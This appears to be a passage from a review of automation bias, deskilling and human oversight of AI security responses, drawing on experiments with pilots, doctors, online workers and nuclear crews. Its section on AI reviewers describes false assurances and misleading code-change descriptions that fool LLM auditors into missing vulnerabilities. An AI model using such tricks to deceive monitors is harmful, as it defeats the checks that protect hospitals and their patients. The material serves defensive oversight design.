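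The largest of the recent experiments is by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, who recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports along with a greenhouse-gas figure "according to the AI", and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the mistakes. They varied three things at random:

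- whether workers who rejected a figure had to enter the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75

Workers who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions than workers who only had to click. They accepted more wrong suggestions, a result the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. As a result, their accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66%. Neither the early suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference.

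The kind of mistake mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. When spotting the mistake required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%. Everyone saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made alone. Similarly, a hospital analyst may easily notice that a proposal names the wrong workstation but miss that the "attack" is normal behaviour for an infusion-pump server.

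### What makes people accept wrong advice

There is good evidence that people reject suggestions less often when rejecting takes work. Survey researchers had repeatedly seen the same pattern before Beck and colleagues tested it with AI suggestions. Security software creates this imbalance if an analyst can approve a proposal with one click but has to write a reason for rejecting it. The effect in the experiment was modest, but its task, checking a figure in a table, takes much less effort than phoning a busy hospital ward at three in the morning.

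**Workload and time pressure.** Complacency is classically linked to handling several tasks at once, but Rosbach and colleagues note that people also over-rely on automation when they have only one task, perhaps because the automation's output is hard to verify. In earlier experiments, time pressure increased reliance on automation in some cases and reduced it in others. In the pathology experiment, a ten-second countdown raised the weight that experts gave the AI from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it.

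In those cases, the experts' average error was 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

**A good track record can increase automation bias.** Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. This is consistent with the experiment described earlier, in which people were worse at noticing a small drop in reliability if the aid had started out 90% reliable. Beck and colleagues found no effect from the first three suggestions, but three are too few to establish a track record.

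Checking less often can also be a reasonable response to software that is usually right. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong and each check takes five minutes, an analyst spends more than eight hours checking for every mistake found. Few analysts would keep that up for months, and a manager who saw the queue growing might well tell them to stop checking.

People's estimates of an aid's reliability are a poor guide to how they will use it. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

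**Stated confidence.** Kahn and colleagues told people either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the adviser described as well tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the description was unrelated to accuracy. They saw the cadets' response as good judgement, but it would be only if the description were true. A vendor's inflated confidence score may most mislead the people who read such labels most carefully.

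An operator's confidence seems to be linked to both lower and higher reliance on AI, depending on when it is measured. Pathologists who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, though this result was only just statistically significant. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Agreeing with a machine may make people feel sure, or people may agree more readily when the case looks easy, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

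Operators may check less if they feel that the software or a colleague is responsible for catching mistakes. In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more commission errors (following the aid's wrong advice), with a correlation of 0.66. They were asked about this after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

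Skitka also tested whether a second person reduces errors by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The co-pilot in each pair also had to solve arithmetic problems, so they couldn't watch the instruments constantly, but a second analyst on a hospital's night shift would have other work too. Requiring a second approval may therefore prevent few additional errors.

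Making people formally accountable may not help either. In Mosier and colleagues' study of pilots, holding them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The failed bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment also suggests that accountability may not help, though £0.75 for one worker in ten was a weak incentive.

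**Attitudes to AI.** Among the online workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions, and sceptics were more accurate overall. This held after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. However, most of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favours people inclined to reject them. If the software were right nine times in ten, the same scepticism could easily lower accuracy.

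### Rejecting good advice

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the advice is better. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people rejected an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall. A security analyst who remembers the software isolating a healthy workstation may hesitate the next time it proposes isolating a machine, even if that machine has ransomware.

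In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Hospital clinicians make a less dramatic version of this error when they wrongly override medication alerts.

Kahn and colleagues report that both the cadets and the public rejected good advice in about 45% of trials, much more often than they accepted bad advice. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about what one would expect if it includes every easier round with AI advice, even those where the cadet already agreed with the AI. About half of those rounds, or 258, would have come with correct advice, and they count 229 rejections. Since cadets got 77% right in practice, in many of those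 229 cases the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The pathology experiment gives somewhat better evidence that experts are reluctant to follow the AI. They rarely followed it across the 25% line when it disagreed with their first estimate, and Rosbach and colleagues thought the experts were reluctant whether the AI was right or wrong. More experienced staff gave the AI less weight, with a difference of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups. That protects them from bad advice but also reduces how much they benefit from good advice.

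Making operators more suspicious is therefore not enough. When the software is usually right, an operator who rejects more proposals without checking them mostly blocks correct responses, as at hospitals B and C in the earlier example. A useful operator rejects wrong proposals at a much higher rate than right ones, which usually requires information the software lacks, such as what ward staff say on the phone.

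### From experiments to operators in an emergency

The share of wrong advice that people followed ranges from about 8% among the cadets to 65% among Skitka's students, but neither group resembles night-shift analysts or control-room engineers. Trained operators know their systems and have a stake in the outcome, which should make them better at catching mistakes.

Some evidence supports this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing realistic work. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

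Expertise doesn't guarantee that an operator will catch a wrong recommendation, as the pilots and pathologists show, and it has to be relevant to the decision. A security analyst may be an expert on ransomware and know nothing about infusion pumps, which leaves the analyst in much the same position as an online worker who doesn't know the reporting rules.

Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the problem. The aid in Skitka's experiment was wrong on 12 events in 100, the advice about aircraft was wrong about half the time, and four of the last seven suggestions in Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong. Software that meets a 90% or 99% precision threshold is wrong less often, in at most 10% or 1% of its proposals. If a good track record makes people check less, operators who have approved correct proposals for months should be more likely to miss a wrong one than volunteers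 who saw several in half an hour. Volunteers also know that someone is studying their decisions, and most experiments are too short for them to get bored.

Emergencies are even harder to reproduce. A countdown on a single image puts pressure on one decision, whereas the operators at Milford Haven were under pressure for about five hours. The pathologists also had no way to ask for more information, while an analyst can often ring the ward or look at another log. None of these experiments tested whether people still do so when ten proposals arrive at once.

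Direct evidence from the people who would approve automated responses is scarce. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a planned experiment on how security analysts judge alerts, with 15 practitioners and 25 graduate students standing in for analysts, but leaves the trial to future work. For control rooms, the AI4REALNET project had reported no results from trials with operators by September 2025. Until trial results are available, a hospital that needs a value for *a* could apply its gating rule with both 8% and 65%, and look more closely at any action whose mode changes between the two.

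## What happens when operators must take over

Operators sometimes have to run a process themselves because the software has crashed or reached a limit, or because an intruder has compromised it. Nurses then go back to paper charts, and a water company's engineers open valves by hand. How well they manage depends partly on what they were doing while the software was working.

### Bainbridge's argument

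Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a plant can make its operators' job harder. Designers leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators also have to monitor the automation and take over when it goes wrong, which requires skill, knowledge and an up-to-date picture of the process. They used to get all three from controlling the plant themselves.

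Bainbridge argues that physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. The process is also probably behaving strangely at the moment of take-over, so the operator needs more skill than usual. In studies of process operators, experienced operators moved a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshot and the output swung around the target. These studies compared two groups and didn't follow anyone whose skill was fading. Manual skill matters more for a chemical reactor than for an infected workstation, which an analyst can isolate with a click.

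People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, most of whom have since retired, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills.

Operators need time to build up a picture of the process. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't get that time.

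Monitoring doesn't fill these gaps. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on a display. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer makes decisions faster than people and takes more into account, nobody can check each decision as it happens.

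The argument is weaker where automation often needs help because, as Bainbridge accepts, operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The most reliable systems rarely need anyone, so they may require the most spending on training. A security analyst could be in both situations, with daily practice at reading alerts but none at helping a hospital run without its network.

### Losing track of the process

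*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a nurse may see the rate on an infusion pump, understand that it is too low for the patient, and expect their blood pressure to fall.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects this awareness. Volunteers kept different amounts of control while making navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. The program then failed, and they had to decide alone. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. Under full automation, volunteers still noticed the basic facts but understood less of what they meant. They lost less awareness when they kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

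This happened within a single session, which is too short for skills to fade. Frequent drills may keep an analyst's skills fresh, but an analyst woken at three in the morning still needs time to find out which machines the software has isolated and why.

Automation can also hide the problem that the operator will have to handle. Suppose a tank is leaking and its controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level until the valve is fully open, and then the level falls quickly. Bainbridge proposes that the automation report unusual movements of its own controls. A display of the valve position, with an alarm if it drifts, would reveal this leak much earlier.

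*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists such hidden faults among "systemic" automation failures, in which the software itself may have no defect. Two automatic systems can also work against each other, or one can act correctly on a faulty sensor reading. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which Skraaning gives as an example, the automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data. An operator waiting for the software to crash could miss all of these failures.

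### The lumberjack effect

Many researchers expect more automation to improve performance while it works but make failures worse. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the meta-analysis, summarise it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

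The meta-analysis counted a system as more automated if it took on later stages of a task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing data, or did more of the work within a stage. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the designs by automation and by how well people performed with them, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The result is +1 if performance improved with every increase in automation and −1 if it worsened with every increase.

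| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three results were statistically significant, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. The correlations measure how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much, so an experiment in which people took two seconds longer to respond could count as much as one in which they crashed the simulated plant.

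The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. The correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a reason for concern but weak evidence for a general rule.

If the pattern holds, it affects recommendation mode as well as automatic mode, because the software selects the action in both. An analyst who only approves or rejects proposals may get little practice at choosing between isolating a system, blocking an address and disabling an account. Alert-only mode preserves that practice but makes responses slower on ordinary days.

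### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most of the 18 experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) instead analysed an experiment with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. A computerised system guided the crews through plant procedures at varying levels of automation. As automation increased, their situation awareness rose, contrary to the prediction, and they handled failures no worse.

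Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure was a valve in the plant that didn't close, while the procedure system kept working. Good software might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that reveals little about what the crew would do if the software gave wrong instructions or stopped. To measure situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators which plant readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect. It also didn't measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings of their difficulties did fit the lumberjack effect.

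The first objection is the strongest. The experiment gives some reassurance about plant faults that occur while the automation is working, but very little about operators taking over from the automation.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 simulator study in which automation took a nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, with operators supporting it when systems failed. Experts identified 17 probable cases in the records where operators had lost track, but further analysis did not find the expected fall in performance. In an earlier experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on how people handled failures. Most participants in that experiment were not licensed operators according to one part of the presentation, but they were according to another.

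In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so laboratory results can't predict how a control room will perform. If they are right, it would also be risky to apply results from one control room to another, or to a hospital.

### Why trained crews may do better

Experiments at Norway's Halden research centre suggest that working habits explain part of the difference. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes one in which a computerised procedure showed a green tick if a plant reading met a requirement and a red cross if it didn't. The researchers made some marks wrong. Operators without licences noticed the false crosses but missed the false ticks. Someone is likely to investigate a false cross because it holds up the procedure, which a false tick does not.

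In a follow-up at a power plant's training simulator, the crew caught the false ticks because they checked everything, as their plant's written rules required and as they had trained to do. Bye asks how this checking affects workload, since other research found that confirming computerised steps burdened the shift supervisor.

Crew members can also consult each other. In another Halden study, crews with higher ratings for how well they thought together diagnosed a complex accident faster (a correlation of −0.60 between rating and diagnosis time), but the ratings had no relation to diagnosis time in a typical accident (0.01). An analyst alone on a hospital's night shift has no one to consult, and the volunteers in many laboratory experiments didn't either.

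Full-scale simulator studies can also miss a modest effect of automation when they test few crews, because crews differ in their habits and scenarios differ in their difficulties. Halden has been planning experiments, through 2026, on how individual operators cope when the automation itself fails. These should provide a more direct test, although they won't show how a full crew would respond.

### Does skill fade when AI helps?

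The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

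Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

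The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, the centres became much busier. Including examinations with AI, the study covers 74% more procedures from the later period (1,382) than from the earlier one. Tired or hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine and lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations.

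Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost their skill. They worked with AI on some days and without it on others, and may have searched less carefully without it because they had got used to its help. A reminder might correct that, but lost skill would need retraining.

A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI.

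| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also did not measurably improve with the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

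AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

These studies show that deskilling is possible, but they don't establish how common or large it is. In a US survey cited in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

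Losing a skill is harmless if nobody will need it again. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Over 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. The comparison works less well for cyberattacks, which can disable the new technology and leave staff with only the old method. A control-room operator may also go a year without running a pump by hand, while the colonoscopy doctors still worked without AI on some days.

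### Drills for manual operation

Bainbridge first suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Where this is impractical, they need a simulator. A very simple one can teach them how a plant generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. Supervisors need practice too, since operators will call them when something goes wrong.

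How much a person can usefully do depends on how quickly a failure causes harm.

| Situation | Bainbridge's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Stopping the process is simple and cheap | Shut it down automatically |
| Failure takes a few seconds, with no warning | Provide a reliable automatic response, or don't build the plant if a failure would be unacceptable |
| Failure is slower, but there is little time to think | Train operators until the response is second nature, and automate any steps they have no time for |
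| The process can be left for several minutes | Let operators work out what is happening and shut it down by hand |

No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wants operators to practise general strategies on problems that the trainer understands but they don't. Written procedures are useful but can't cover everything. A hospital that drills only for an outage of its medication system may be badly prepared for an attack that leaves the system running but alters doses.

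Bainbridge also warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A hospital can instead announce a drill and have one ward work from paper for two hours while a separate team watches the electronic records for anything dangerous. The drill should include a night shift and cut off everything an attack might disable, including any workstation that prints the paper charts. The hospital can count late doses and measure how long staff take to enter the paper records afterwards.

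Operators who have learned to work from computer displays may lose those displays in the emergency that requires them to take over. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to wire displays of the main readings directly to the plant and use software only for the detail. At a pumping station, this could be a pressure gauge on the pipe with a list of safe readings beside it.

### Staffing a long fallback

On 23 December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within hours. The control centres were not fully working more than two months later, so staff kept operating some equipment manually. They could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them.

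A long fallback needs many more people than a short one. Suppose one operator normally controls 12 pumping stations from a screen. Covering that post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five employees if each works 40 hours and is absent 15% of the time. If every station needs someone on site, the company can get through the first two days with 24 people working 12-hour shifts. To continue for weeks at normal hours, it needs about 60. If one person can look after three neighbouring stations, 20 people are enough.

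The company should work out these numbers before it cuts staff because of the automation. Retired employees and neighbouring companies might help, but a regional attack could leave the neighbours short of people too. The Irish health service took four months to recover fully, so a plan that covers only a weekend may end long before the systems are restored.

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the OT Cyber Coalition published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that keeping operations going during disruption should be a central aim of US AI security policy. For a water company, that could mean paying for spare staff and hand-operated valves, which look wasteful in years without an attack.

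Somebody also has to keep an overview while everyone else is busy with manual work. Nuclear plants may have a shift technical advisor for this. In a Halden study that Bye describes, the advisor did not improve crews' general performance, plausibly because the supervisor delegated tasks to the advisor, who then became another member of the team. Advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew by video from a separate room. When a hospital falls back to manual work, one senior nurse could similarly track which wards are running late, and should refuse to help with the charts.

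## Ways to make human approval a real check

Researchers have tested many ways to help people catch wrong proposals without rejecting too many right ones, but hardly any of the tests involved security analysts or control-room operators. Some involved doctors or veterinarians, and many involved online workers with only a small payment at stake.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An operator who sees the software's answer first may look only for evidence that fits it. A hospital could hide the proposed action until the analyst has decided, as it might during an alert-only trial.

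*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this and two similar designs on 199 online workers. Workers saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. In some rounds, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In others, workers had to choose an ingredient first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

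When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, workers followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with the three slower designs. Workers with no AI did best on those meals, getting 49% right, compared with 27% for the slower designs and 8% for immediate advice. Across all meals, the slower designs did about as well as immediate advice (57% right compared with 56%), so they probably also led workers to reject more good suggestions. The three slower designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is the best of them.

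In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI's findings from the start with radiologists who recorded their own first. Nineteen veterinary radiologists, eleven in the first group and eight in the second, looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. For the abnormalities experts were most likely to agree on, those who recorded their own findings first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% versus 96%). Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

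Judging first added no measurable time. The median was 152 seconds an image, against 139 for the other group, but the averages were almost the same (189 and 191 seconds). However, the radiologists who judged first revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion in such cases. People who have already committed to an answer may ignore advice even when it is good.

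*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no overall benefit from having doctors answer before they saw an AI's analysis. In the trial, 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first scored almost 9 percentage points higher. Answering first took 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 for seeing the analysis first. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers left out doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

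Having operators make their own judgment before they see the AI's assessment makes most sense where they have information of their own. For example, an analyst can call a hospital ward about a maintenance script just as well before seeing that the software estimates an 80% chance of an attack.

### Explanations that make checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked 340 online workers which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the workers also saw the AI's route highlighted, and the route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The highlighting did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, it reduced how often they did, because following a line is much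 easier than solving a maze of that size.

A proposal for responding to suspected ransomware could name the program that renamed the files and the account that started it. The analyst can check both with the maintenance team in a minute, whereas a paragraph arguing that the activity "is consistent with ransomware" gives them nothing to check.

Such arguments can still persuade people. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them. Half of the answers were wrong. This table gives the share of wrong answers that participants accepted, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

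| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments on both sides helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but the differences are uncertain because each group had only 25 people.

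People may be harder to mislead if they can check the AI's sources. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which explanations tended to make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify reduced their reliance on wrong ones. However, an analyst with a long queue may not have time to read the sources.

### Displays of uncertainty

A proposal can also show how confident the software is, but this made no significant difference in the experiment with meals. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work in which people adjusted their trust to the AI's confidence score but didn't make better decisions. If the software is 80% confident in each of ten proposals, the analyst can't tell from the scores which two are likely to be wrong.

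A score may be more useful when it comes from a source other than the AI that made the recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating with a traffic-light colour, averaged from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The recommendations were also wrong in half of the cases, far more often than any hospital would accept from its software.

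Operators also need to know what to do when uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends training them to read displays of uncertainty and to trigger a safety barrier when in doubt. This is good advice for a plant that can shut down safely, but an analyst who is unsure about an intensive-care workstation has no equally safe choice.

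### Training with mistakes and planting them in daily work

General training in AI isn't enough to protect people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors with such training. Those given error-free recommendations scored 85%, while those given flawed ones scored 73%.

Practising with an aid that makes mistakes may work better. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 volunteers manage a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Volunteers who had experienced the aid's mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk of accepting a wrong one.

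Training can show that an analyst is able to catch a mistake, but not that they still will at three in the morning. A hospital could test this by occasionally planting a wrong proposal among the real ones. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and afterwards shows the screener which ones were fake.

Researchers have used the same method to study how people rely on chatbots. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used them. Those who relied on the chatbot too much often copied whole paragraphs and did not read the task carefully first. A hospital could record whether its analysts open the evidence before they approve an action.

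Planted proposals also give the hospital its own estimate of *a*, the share of wrong recommendations that operators approve. The estimate will be rough. If an analyst approves 6 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. At five minutes each, those 20 tests take 100 minutes of the analyst's time.

A hospital that plants only obvious mistakes will overestimate how careful its analysts are. In Beck and colleagues' study, online workers caught most wrong digits but less than a third of the mistakes they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. The hospital should tell analysts that tests happen and give them each result immediately, because otherwise they may start rejecting good proposals. The software must discard any planted action that an analyst approves, and it should stop planting actions during a real attack.

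### A second person and personal accountability

If two reviewers each approve 30% of wrong proposals, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 9%. Real pairs may do much worse. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, pairs made as many errors as people working alone. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved a proposal may also check it less carefully, so the hospital should hide the first decision until the second is made.

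A second review doubles the reviewing work and can delay the action. It is easiest to justify for actions that are hard to undo and not urgent, such as upgrading a controller's firmware.

Making one named person answer for each approval takes almost no time, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that online workers accepted fewer wrong answers when more money depended on being right. But a small bonus had no clear effect in Beck and colleagues' study, nor did holding pilots accountable in Mosier and colleagues' study.

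Accountability can also make people reject good advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers classified images with an AI that was right 85% of the time. They followed its recommendations less often when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their performance fell. An analyst who expects blame for a needless isolation could similarly reject necessary ones. To avoid this, the hospital should also review attacks that continued after an analyst rejected an isolation.

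### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI can review every proposal within seconds at any hour. It can rate proposals for the analyst, as in the traffic-light trial, or hide the weakest ones. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* that suppressing poor predictions can help people and AI perform better together.

The benefit of having a second AI check the first one's proposals depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose 10 of the first AI's 100 proposals are wrong and the second normally catches 80% of wrong proposals. If their mistakes are independent, two wrong proposals get through. If five of the ten have a cause that also misleads the second AI, it misses all five and one of the others, so six get through. Using models from different developers may help but doesn't guarantee independence. Both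 could mistake an unusual maintenance script for ransomware because neither has seen anything like it.

A second AI may also accept what the first system tells it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models program code and notes from an analysis tool, then asked them to look for security flaws. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, or warned that an existing check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

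The false assurances made the models up to 19 percentage points less likely to detect real flaws. The false warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Telling the models to treat the notes as unproven did not work reliably. Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the model which notes were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

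For a hospital, the dangerous statements would be reassuring ones, such as "the workstation at the next desk still works". The second AI should test that claim by contacting the workstation, without relying on the first system's summary. It also shouldn't see the analyst's decision beforehand. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when doctors answered first, its answer included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

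Intruders can exploit this tendency to accept reassurance. Liu and Gao cite a study in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers. An attacker inside a hospital's network could similarly try labelling malware as scheduled maintenance.

### When people with AI outperform the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, each comparing the performance of people, AI, and people with AI on the same task. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

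| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

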